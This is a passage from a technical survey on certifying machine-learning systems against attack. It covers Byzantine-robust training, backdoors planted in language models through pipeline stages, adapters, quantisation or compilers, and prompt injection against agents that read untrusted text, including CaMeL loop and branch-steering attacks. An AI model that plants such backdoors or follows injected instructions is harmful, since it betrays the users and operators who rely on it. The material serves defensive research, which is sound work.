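Suppose five machines send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100 for the same weight, and the last machine is Byzantine. The honest machines average 1.0, but the mean of all five numbers is 20.8, so one machine can move the update to any value. A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest numbers and averages the rest, which gives 1.03. Sending 1.2 instead of 100 would have had the same effect on the trimmed mean and looked much less suspicious.

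Other robust rules take the median for each weight, or the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients (the geometric median). A rule called Krum picks the one gradient that lies closest to its neighbours. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common measure for such rules. If at most f of n machines are Byzantine, with f less than n/2, a rule F is *(f, κ)-robust* when

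‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the machines in S)

for all possible gradients x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f machines, where x̄ is the average gradient in S. The server doesn't know which machines are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every set that might be the honest one. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest gradients.

In the example, the squared error is about 0.0011, which is 0.22 times the honest variance of 0.005. The ratio is higher for some other inputs. Allouah and colleagues show that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for one Byzantine machine among five.

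### Mixing the gradients first

Allouah and colleagues also propose applying *nearest-neighbour mixing* before the robust rule. Mixing replaces each gradient with the average of the n − f gradients closest to it, including itself. In the example, each honest number becomes 1.0. The attacker's 100 becomes 25.8, because three of the four numbers in its average are honest. The trimmed mean of the mixed numbers is exactly 1.0.

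If a rule has coefficient κ, they prove that mixing followed by the same rule has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

This is a composition theorem because it uses only one fact about the second step, so it applies to every rule for which that fact is known. It helps most with rules such as Krum, whose known κ doesn't shrink towards zero as the share of Byzantine machines falls. With one Byzantine machine among 100 and κ = 1, mixing lowers the bound from 1 to 0.16.

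Because of the factor of 8, the new bound can be lower than the old κ only if fewer than one machine in nine is Byzantine. But mixing also helped in experiments where the share was much higher. Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 17 machines, four of them Byzantine, and gave each machine very different proportions of the digits. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks.

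| Rule | Used alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |
| Median for each weight | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |

With no attackers, ordinary averaging reached 98.0%. The figures slightly overstate every method's performance because they record the best accuracy at any point in training, and an attack other than the five tested might do more harm. The trimmed mean's κ already shrinks in proportion to f/n, the best possible rate, yet its accuracy without mixing fell to 27.5%, so an optimal rate in theory does not ensure high accuracy in practice.

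### When honest machines disagree

One machine may hold all the invoices from foreign suppliers, so its gradients look unusual even though it is honest. The server can't reliably tell such a machine from an attacker. Let G² be a limit on the variance of the honest machines' gradients. Allouah and colleagues prove that T steps of training with an (f, κ)-robust rule produce a model for which

‖gradient on the honest machines' data‖² ≤ 4κG² + C/T,

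where C depends on the starting model and the smoothness of the loss. More training shrinks the second term but not the first.

Earlier research proved that no training method can guarantee a remaining error below a floor proportional to (f/n) · G². In the experiment with four Byzantine machines out of 17, κ is at least 4/9, so the theorem can't guarantee a squared gradient below about 1.8G². A company that owns all its machines can reduce G by shuffling the documents among them, but this isn't possible in federated learning, where clients keep their own data.

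### Machines that hold successive layers

Many models are too large for one machine. In *pipeline parallelism*, the first machine holds the first few layers, the next machine holds the next few, and so on. Each machine passes its layers' outputs, called activations, to the next stage. Gradients for those activations then travel in the other direction. Several machines usually hold copies of each stage so that the system can process several batches of text at once.

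Robust averaging doesn't work on the activations passed between stages. Machines at the same stage process different text, so their activations should differ, and the next stage needs the activations for its own batch. A false activation also affects every later stage. One solution is to have a second machine repeat each computation, but that halves the speed of training.

Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose a cheaper check. They place trusted machines, called verifiers, between the stages, and all signals pass through them. The method works as follows:

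1. Only honest machines take part at first, for 1,000 steps in most of the tests. The verifiers record what normal signals look like.
2. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations at its stage. At every step, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the mean of the current activations. The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients.
3. The verifier measures how far each machine's signal lies from the running average. It uses four measures of distance, including the average absolute difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign.
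4. It flags a machine if any of these distances is too far from the median of recent distances. The threshold is a multiple of the spread of the middle half of those distances, and the software adjusts it to keep false alarms rare.
5. After flagging a machine, the verifier warns those at later stages, which then don't blame honest machines for errors they inherited. On the way back, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with the running average.
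6. A machine is out after five flags, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one flag. A deviation 100 times the threshold leads to an immediate ban.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The proof by Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues resembles the gain-and-margin rule. An attacker who stays below the threshold τ can change the activations only by a limited amount. This changes the model's update by at most that amount multiplied by the share of malicious machines at the stage, the gains of all later stages, and a factor for the stage's own weights. Training then approaches a region around a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and the region grows with this product.

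The product can be very large when the attacker is near the start of the pipeline. If 14 later stages each have a gain of 2, they magnify the change by a factor of up to 16,384. The theorem assumes that all the gains are finite, but nobody has proved useful values for ordinary transformers. The theorem therefore shows which quantities matter but doesn't give a usable limit for a real training run.

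The proof also has a gap. It shows that a small enough change will escape detection, but security requires the converse, that any change which escapes detection is small. The converse fails for at least two of the four measures. One rescales the signals before comparing them and another compares only their signs, so doubling every activation changes neither result. The converse does hold for the average absolute difference, because if the honest and altered signals are both within τ of the running average, they are within 2τ of each other. Since a machine has to pass all four checks, the proof could probably be repaired with a different constant.

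### Tests of SENTINEL

Most of the tests used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines, with eight at each of 16 stages. Two of the eight at each stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the malicious machines attacked at the same time. Without verification, attacks on activations raised the final loss from 3.82 to as much as 11.76. With verification, the final loss never went above 3.85.

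Attacks on the gradients were harder to detect. SENTINEL never detected machines that reversed their gradients or flipped the signs of random entries, and the final loss rose to between 3.89 and 3.99. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little damage. These results broadly support this, although the loss was clearly higher than in normal training.

The largest model had 4 billion parameters and trained on 176 machines. SENTINEL caught 68.6% of the malicious machines, and the final loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 without an attack. An attack designed to imitate the running averages failed completely in a separate test on the smaller model, but other designs might do better. When more than 60% of the malicious machines attacked together, false alarms increased significantly.

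### Four attackers in one stage

SENTINEL depends on several assumptions about who controls the machines:

- Honest machines hold the first and last layers, which process the users' data and compute the loss.
- Every machine is honest during the warm-up. The model's owner could run one copy of the pipeline alone and admit volunteers later.
- The verifiers are trustworthy. They don't need graphics processors, and Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that each costs about an eighth as much per hour as a worker.
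- Machines at the same stage honestly average their gradients for the weights they share. A robust rule could relax this assumption.
- Fewer than half of the machines at every stage are malicious.

Training still worked when SENTINEL was combined with Krum and with another robust rule. However, the attackers in that test tampered only with signals between stages, so it didn't show that the combined defences work when attackers also target the averages.

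The last assumption is much stricter than it sounds. If 128 machines all send gradients to one server, a robust rule can in principle tolerate 63 Byzantine ones. If the same machines form 16 stages of eight, four attackers in the same stage, about 3% of all the machines, are enough to break the assumption.

If a SENTINEL verifier flags more than half of a stage at once, it treats this as a natural change in the data and clears the flags. Five attackers in a stage of eight could exploit this by misbehaving at the same time.

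Assigning machines to stages at random helps if there are few attackers. Four attackers would all land in the same stage only about once in 9,500 assignments. But if a quarter of the 128 machines were malicious, an average of 1.7 stages would have at least four attackers. This risk did not arise in the experiments because the researchers fixed the number of malicious machines at each stage.

Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers random assignment can tolerate. For 16 stages of eight machines each and a 5% chance of failure, it gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. With 100 machines per stage, it would allow 528 attackers among the 1,600 machines.

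### Backdoors that leave training undisturbed

SENTINEL is meant to stop attackers from disrupting training, and its designers leave backdoors for future work.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) demonstrated what they believe is the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on financial conversations in a four-stage pipeline. The attacker controlled only the second stage and never saw the text or the model's answers. By gradually altering that stage's weights, the attacker made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger word. The share of safe responses to such requests fell from 80% to 6%, while the loss on ordinary conversations barely changed. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests.

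Nobody has tested SENTINEL against this attack. Its assumptions also don't cover the experiment, because each stage ran on a single machine, so the attacker controlled the entire second stage.

A backdoor can also spread between machines that each hold a full model. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that fine-tune a shared language model without a central server. Each trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and averages it with its neighbours' adapters. In one test with 16 participants, a single attacker planted a backdoor that made models refuse any request containing a trigger word. Honest participants never trained on a poisoned example, but they picked up the backdoor through averaging and passed it on. The attack had little visible effect for the first twelve rounds, but the worst-affected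 honest participant's model later refused up to 78% of requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without an attacker.

Biswas and colleagues' defence, CHORUS, tests each adapter's behaviour before averaging. In the first test, a participant shows the adapter an example of a refusal and measures how readily the adapter copies it, since backdoored adapters do so more often. Everyone who received the same adapter then votes on whether to reject it. The second test collects refusal phrases that the adapter may have memorised and checks how the adapter responds to them. In the main experiment, the first test missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the second missed 8%, but none got past both.

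CHORUS reduced the average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. The experiments tested only backdoors that cause refusals, so the result may not hold for the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues built. CHORUS also needs a majority of every participant's neighbours to be honest, so a few well-placed attackers could defeat it even if most participants were honest.

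### From convergence to predictions

The convergence theorems can't rule out a backdoor even when all their assumptions hold. They bound the gradient of the loss on honest data, but very different models can have a gradient of zero. Suppose a model has a single weight w, its loss on the honest documents is (w² − 1)², and its score for a stamped invoice is w. The loss and its gradient are both zero at w = 1 and at w = −1. If a positive score means "hold" and a negative one means "pay", an attacker who steers training from w = 1 to w = −1 changes the invoice's label from "hold" to "pay" without violating the theorems' bound.

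*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) bounds the expected difference between a model's loss on the honest machines' training data and its loss on new examples from the same sources. It finds that Byzantine machines can increase this difference more than poisoned data can. Because the bound applies to an average, the model could still give a wrong answer on the specific invoice an attacker targets.

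A certificate for the finished classifier has to start from known weights or predictions. The previous section described methods that bound the weights after poisoning. If the company had a similar bound for Byzantine machines and could prove how quickly the classifier's scores change with its weights, it could combine the two using the gain-and-margin rule. A limit on the gradient isn't enough to apply that rule, because it doesn't determine how far the attacked weights are from the ones that honest training would have produced.

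### A vote among groups of machines

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) avoids the problem by certifying predictions directly. The method trains many models, each on a random selection of clients, and takes a majority vote. It certified correct answers for 88% of handwritten digits when 20 of 1,000 clients were malicious.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version in which each client belongs to exactly one group, so a malicious client can corrupt only one model, whatever it sends. If 40 of 51 models output "hold" and 11 output "pay", 14 malicious clients cannot change the label, because at worst they would narrow the vote to 26 against 25. With 500 groups, the method certified correct labels for 81% of digits against 100 malicious clients among 1,000.

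This is the same argument as the vote among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, but it must count clients instead of documents because one malicious client can invent any number of documents. The company could also certify the individual models against small changes to the invoice, as described in the previous section. The combined certificate would cover both Byzantine machines and evasion.

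Grouping is less reliable when clients hold very different data. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength of the certificate then depends heavily on which clients share a group. Its method estimates what kind of data each client has from the client's first update, then mixes clients with different kinds of data in each group. In the paper's tests, this tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping.

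But the new grouping weakens the proof. FLCert's version with separate groups assigns clients by fixed user IDs, so an attacker can't change anyone else's group. Nakada and colleagues use the clients' updates to form groups, so a malicious client could send a misleading first update that changes the groups of several honest clients and alters more than one model. Their certificate still assumes that each malicious client causes only one lost vote. As with the cascade of classifiers, the attacker may be able to influence a choice that the certificate treats as fixed.

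Voting could in principle protect pipeline parallelism too. If the eight copies of a 16-stage pipeline trained eight separate models, each attacker could spoil at most one of them. A unanimous vote would then be safe against any three attackers, even if they planted backdoors. However, each model would be trained with only an eighth of the data and computation, and the company would have to run all eight for every prediction.

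## Does a certificate still hold for the model that is served?

A certificate for a finished classifier is a proof about a mathematical function, and the program on the company's servers only approximates that function. The program shrinks each scan, runs a compressed model that a compiler has rearranged for speed, and rounds the result of nearly every calculation. Most certifiers ignore these differences; FullCert, for example, assumes exact arithmetic. The served model can therefore change its answer inside the certified radius even when the proof is correct.

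### Rounding

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so then subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The order of addition can therefore change the result, and different programs that run the same network add in different orders.

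In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested a verifier that is meant to decide exactly whether a small network is robust at a given image. They dimmed 64 test images until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched for slightly altered versions that the running network classified differently. They repeated this with five standard routines for the same calculation and found false certificates in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and routine. A fast routine with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of them.

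Those images were unusual because dimming had put them at the very edge of what the verifier could prove. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unmodified test images. They searched for altered inputs just inside the reported radius, which rounding errors in the certifier's own calculation can make slightly too large.

| Classifier | Attacks that succeeded inside the certified radius |
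|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Over 50% |
| Linear support vector machines, handwritten digits | Up to 23% |
| Ordinary neural network, handwritten digits | 15.8% |
| Randomised smoothing, handwritten digits | Up to 21% |

The first three figures should be zero, but they count an attack as successful if ordinary software, which also rounds, measures the change as no larger than the radius. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper limit on the size of the change, the success rate fell to about 5% for random linear classifiers and at most 0.16% for support vector machines. The errors were often tiny, in one case in the 13th decimal place of the radius. An attacker gains little from errors that small, but subtracting a small safety allowance from every radius isn't a reliable fix, because rounding errors grow with the number of calculations and the size of the numbers. It is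 easy to construct a linear classifier whose radius is wrong by more than 0.1.

### Sound arithmetic and its cost

Jin and colleagues repaired the calculation with interval arithmetic that always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The certifier then reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

The served network also rounds its numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that interval arithmetic is sound for a served network if the interval calculation uses exactly the same precision and order of operations as the server. Otherwise the served network's output can fall outside the interval. They also built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only at a certain precision or with a certain order of addition. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested reliably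 detected the behaviour that depended on precision.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much this matters for Tobler and colleagues' certifier, described earlier, which calculates with exact fractions and assumes that the network does too. Murray found false certificates for all three image networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the radii people normally use found none.

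The result changed when Murray altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors. The digit network still classified 98.33% of images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the network that classifies small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of the certified images. Rounding is therefore a minor problem for a company that trains its own classifier, but a more serious one when somebody else supplies the weights.

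Murray's own certifier proves a limit on the rounding error for every input within the radius and subtracts that limit from the gap between the scores. The table shows the percentage of test images that were both certified and correctly classified.

| Images | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
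| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Small colour photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The extra measurements come from running the same network at 64-bit precision before deployment. Certifying an image takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. An older verifier, GPUPoly, accounts for rounding at each step of its analysis and loses far more certifications as a result. Its 32-bit version verified 0.02% of the clothing images, compared with 49.43% when rounding is ignored. Neither method could certify anything for networks that run in 16-bit floating point, which is a serious limitation because large models commonly use 16 bits or fewer.

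### How much difference a certificate can absorb

The same idea works for any difference between the verified model and the served one. Suppose each score from the served model is within d of the verified model's score for every page in the certified region. At worst, the highest score falls by d and the second-highest rises by d, so the gap between them shrinks by 2d. The certificate still holds if it guarantees a gap larger than 2d throughout the region.

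In the earlier example, "hold" scored 0.8, "pay" scored 0.2, and a change of size r could narrow the 0.6 gap by at most 4r. A change of up to 0.075 therefore leaves a gap of at least 0.30. If d is 0.1, the served model's gap is still at least 0.10, so its label stays the same. The largest radius the company can claim falls from 0.15 to 0.10, because 0.6 − 4r now has to exceed 2d, which is 0.2.

This calculation uses the verified model's scores, 0.8 and 0.2. If the company reads the scores from the served model instead, each may already be off by 0.1, so the gap between the verified model's scores could be only 0.4, which reduces the radius to 0.05. For the same reason, Murray subtracts two error terms, one for the page the server received and one for the altered page.

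Differences of this kind also affect the gain-and-margin rule. If a verified stage has gain g and the served version's output is always within distance d of the verified output, then changing the input by e can change the served output by up to g · e + 2d. The 2d term acts like a side input, and later stages can magnify it. It remains even when e is tiny, so the served stage has no finite gain in the strict sense.

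It is hard to prove that d holds everywhere in the region. Measuring the difference on ordinary invoices gives a typical value, but an attacker will look for the page where the difference is largest.

### Compression

Quantisation changes a model much more than rounding does. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a recent version of the attack mentioned earlier, in which quantisation brings out hidden behaviour. Their models behaved normally at full precision. After quantisation, the attack succeeded in 86.00% of tests at making models refuse harmless requests, 97.69% at making them comply with harmful ones, and 92.40% at making them insert advertisements. *Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrates the same weakness in GGUF, a widely used format for compressed language models.

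The attacker doesn't have to supply the whole model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, studied adapters, the small sets of weights added in fine-tuning. A malicious adapter passed its checks when attached to an honest model at full precision. Once the owner quantised that model, the adapter changed selected decisions, such as whether to block a piece of content. The attacker didn't need to know which quantisation settings the owner would choose. Li and colleagues conclude that owners should test an adapter before and after quantisation, and again whenever the settings change. This closes an obvious gap, but passing these tests doesn't certify the model.

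A certificate can apply to the compressed model if the certifier analyses that model. One approach is to prove a limit on how much the original and compressed networks can differ over a whole region of inputs. This limit is the d in the condition above. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) is a recent study of such limits. Murray points out that methods for comparing a network with its quantised version usually treat the arithmetic in both as exact, so rounding needs a further allowance.

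Randomised smoothing avoids the comparison because it needs only the outputs of the model being run. If the company classifies the noisy copies with the compressed model, the certificate applies to that model. *ARQ* (2024) uses smoothing in this way to choose a precision for each part of a network while keeping its certified robustness high. Jin and colleagues found false certificates for smoothing, so the implementation still has to handle rounding correctly.

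Quantisation can even make a proof easier to transfer. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so that every exact result lies on a grid. If neighbouring grid points are 0.01 apart and the rounding error is always below 0.005, moving each result to the nearest grid point removes the error. The order of addition then makes no difference, so the verifier and the server can calculate exactly the same function. However, researchers know less about training and verifying robust networks of this kind.

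### Compilers, batches and image scaling

A compiler translates a model into faster code for a particular chip, often by merging or reordering calculations. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' outputs before and after compilation with three unmodified commercial compilers. The largest difference in each comparison was between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, and none of the 100 randomly chosen test images changed label. But they found inputs whose label did change for 31 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website.

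Chen and colleagues found these inputs by looking for cases where the two highest scores were almost equal. If d were 10⁻⁶ everywhere, such inputs would pose little threat to a certificate, because a spare gap of two millionths would be enough to protect it. But they also built models in which compilation activated a backdoor. The trigger had no effect until the model was compiled, then worked every time, while ordinary images kept their labels. For those models, d is tiny on ordinary images but large on images with the trigger.

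Testing 100 images also gives only weak evidence about accidental errors. If compilation changed 1% of labels, a random sample of 100 would show no change 37% of the time. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore keeps sampling until it can draw a conclusion with a known chance of error or reaches a fixed limit. Each check makes small random changes to an input and tests whether the original and compiled models disagree on more than 0.1% of them. Of 840 checks, 817 passed, four failed and 19 were inconclusive. This is a good way to catch a faulty compiler, but it can't rule out attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. The method also requires fixed preprocessing and a model whose answer doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

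Many servers don't meet that last requirement because they process several users' requests together, and the batch size can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Szász and colleagues ran one of their specially built digit networks on a graphics processor. It classified 0.11% of test images correctly when the software processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten. Six of the ten verifier configurations missed the problem. The experiment varied only the number of images, but in a shared service other users' traffic affects that number, and an attacker could change it by sending extra requests. A server that always uses the same batch size and order of operations would remove this influence.

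Differences in preprocessing count against the certified radius instead of the gap between scores. Suppose the classifier has a certified radius of 0.3, and the software first shrinks each 4 × 4 block of pixels to a single pixel. If it averages the 16 values, any change to the scan shrinks to at most a quarter of its Euclidean size, so the certificate covers changes of up to 1.2. If it keeps one pixel and discards the other 15, the change may not shrink at all, and the limit is 0.3. Switching image libraries could therefore reduce the limit by three quarters without changing the model.

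Discarding pixels also makes an attack harder to see. Someone who controls the one pixel in 16 that scaling keeps controls the entire page that the classifier receives, while a person looking at the full scan mostly sees the other 15. If the company certifies pages with one scaling method but serves them with another, it must subtract the distance between the two shrunken versions of the page from the certified radius.

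### Forcing the fallback

Soundness rules out false certificates, but it doesn't guarantee that the certifier will certify any given input. When Murray ran the new certifier on the networks with altered weights, it certified nothing at the usual radii. That was safe, but it would leave a company using one of those networks with no certified answers. A service that relies on certificates therefore needs a fallback for uncertified inputs, such as a human reviewer, a slower program or a cautious default. The invoice company could mark every uncertified page "hold".

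An attacker can sometimes trigger the fallback with a small change to the page. In the example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is 0.6, and certifying a radius of 0.1 requires a gap above 0.4. A change of 0.06 could reduce the gap to 0.36, so the certifier would fail even though the label stayed the same. If the gap had been above 0.8, no change of up to 0.1 could have brought it below 0.4. The company could learn how many clean pages would stay certified under attack by counting those with at least twice the necessary gap. This works for certifiers that use a single gain for all inputs, and only if the model itself is trustworthy.

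Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that a backdoor can target the certifier directly. When the attacker adds a trigger to an input, the certifier can no longer prove that the prediction is robust, whether or not the prediction is correct. The attacker can plant the backdoor by supplying the trained model or by poisoning its training data. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of inputs with a certificate by up to 95 percentage points. They also adapted existing backdoor defences, but these had little or no effect.

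The attack makes it risky to rely on a certified percentage measured before deployment. A model may be certifiable on 90% of clean test pages but on almost none that carry the trigger. Certifying every invoice as it arrives avoids that false confidence, because the company knows which answers have a proof, but it also lets the attacker decide how often the fallback runs.

Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices a day, the certifier normally fails on 500, and staff can review 800. If an attacker sends another 1,000 invoices with the trigger, 1,500 need review and the backlog grows by 700 a day. Genuine suppliers then wait longer for their money. If the company clears the backlog by accepting uncertified labels, it loses the certifier's protection. Sending the uncertified pages to a second certified model lets the attacker influence which model decides, which is the problem described earlier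 for cascades.

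## What can be proved about an agent that reads untrusted text?

The agent in the invoice service can send money, and it reads emails that a supplier can write from scratch. A certificate that covers only small changes gives no protection against a completely rewritten email.

Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem. If the limit covers everything the supplier could write, the agent has to act the same way whatever the email contains, so reading the email serves no purpose. Useful guarantees therefore let the attacker write any text and limit what that text can affect.

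### Answering from each passage separately

A language model usually answers from several retrieved passages in a single prompt, so one malicious passage can override the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which runs the model separately on each passage and then combines the answers. They assume an attacker who may know every detail of the system and can write anything in a limited number of passages, placed anywhere in the search results.

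For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then takes a vote. Suppose the search returns ten passages and the attacker can insert two, which replace the two lowest-ranked genuine passages. The inserted passages can't change the votes from the other eight. If six of those votes are for "account A" and two are for "account B", the attacker can at worst make it six to four, and A still wins. If the eight votes split five to three, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no certificate. In general, an answer can be certified only if its lead among the remaining genuine passages is greater than the number of inserted ones.

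Researchers can do this calculation because they know which passages are genuine. The company sees only ten votes, two of which may be false. As in the earlier votes among models, each false vote can change the lead by two, so the company needs a lead of more than four to be sure that clean search results would have given the same answer. A vote of eight to two is enough because the lead is six, but seven to three falls short with a lead of exactly four.

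Voting doesn't work directly for free-text answers, since the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest." One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and has the model answer the question from the common keywords alone. Suppose a keyword must appear in three answers and the attacker controls one passage. Keywords in three or more genuine answers always survive, and those in fewer than two never do, so the attacker can affect only those in exactly two. The certification procedure runs the model with every possible selection of those keywords, and the worst answer sets the guarantee.

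Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with two small models that are now old. With one of ten passages corrupted, they certified correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. The protection doesn't have to reduce ordinary accuracy. On one set of short-answer questions, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack, compared with 69% for the usual single prompt, although only 38% of its answers were certified as correct. Certified accuracy falls as more passages are corrupted, and reaches zero when half are.

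*PRA-RAG* (2026) is a recent method of the same kind. It draws several subsets of three from the retrieved texts and combines their embeddings into one representation, which the model uses to answer. By default, its tests retrieve eight texts and poison one (20%, rounded down). A random subset of three contains the poisoned text 37.5% of the time. With two poisoned texts, 64% of subsets would contain at least one, so overlapping subsets tolerate fewer poisoned texts than separate passages do.

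Both methods suit questions that several documents can answer independently. If the contract is the only document in the company's files that gives a supplier's bank account, there is no genuine majority to protect. Checking an invoice against a purchase order is also difficult, because the model needs to see both at once. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that combine several passages for future work.

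### Fixing the plan before reading the text

Voting protects an answer, but the invoice agent also has to act. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing such an agent between two language models. A privileged model decides what to do but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts this into practice as follows:

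1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the tools' results in variables, whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs something from a document, such as the total on an invoice, it passes the variable to the quarantined model.
4. The interpreter records which sources each value depends on, and checks the values against the company's rules before each tool call.

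For an invoice, the program might read the total, look up the supplier's account in the company's own records, and pay if the total matches the purchase order or hold the invoice if it doesn't. An email that tells the agent to change the supplier's bank details has no effect, even if the quarantined model follows its instructions, because no step in the program changes bank details and the model that writes the steps never reads the email.

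*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term control-flow integrity for the requirement that a run stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may still select a branch already in the plan. For example, a supplier who changes the total on an invoice can switch the result from "pay" to "hold", so control-flow integrity is weaker than non-interference.

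The property is less useful when the plan allows a wide range of actions. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on a banking task in which the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. In two runs, the privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out whatever the file requested, with a branch for each tool. The attacker, who had written the file's contents, could then choose any action while staying within the plan. Both attacks succeeded because the researchers had switched off CaMeL's rules for this test.

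### Tracking where each value came from

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, relies more heavily on such rules. It labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every part is. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

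FIDES plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted results in variables, but the planning model may open a variable when necessary. From then on, the software treats the planner's decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments. The planner can also send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about a variable. An attacker can control only one bit through the answer, which is too little to carry an instruction, so the company's rules may let the plan depend on it.

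Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*, which means that if the secret data in any run had been different, the same sequence of steps would have had the same effect on everything the public can see. The property doesn't cover the choice of steps. If the agent emails an outside auditor only when a balance is low, anyone who sees the email learns something about the balance. They accept this gap because full non-interference would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Their proof also treats the language model as deterministic.

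A proof about labels gives little assurance if the software assigns them incorrectly. Garby and colleagues found such errors in CaMeL, which has no comparable proof. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the account balance is low. CaMeL updates the mark's label only if the program changes the mark. If the balance is high, the mark keeps its public label, although it now reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value count as trusted.

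LLMbda, the programming language described earlier, attaches a label to every value and carries it through every operation. Its non-interference theorem covers every program in the language. The proof was checked in Lean and applies to the actual interpreter that calls the language model.

### Harmful content in permitted actions

An attacker can do damage without adding a step to the plan. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The agent then sends the right person a useless message, even though every label is correct.

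The same weakness can cost money. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and attacked it 1,296 times on banking tasks. Two attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it requested. The attacker had replaced the payment request in the file. Randori lets its planner endorse chosen data in advance, marking it as trusted, and the planner had endorsed this file. Without the endorsement, the software would have blocked both the attack and the genuine payment, because labels record where an instruction came from and can't separate a genuine instruction from a false one in the same file. CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case and placed it outside their threat model.

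Attackers can also exploit the branches in a plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possibilities. Its plans averaged 40 branches, compared with about four in CaMeL's plans for simpler office and banking tasks. A misleading element on a web page can make the quarantined model misreport the screen, which sends the program down a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

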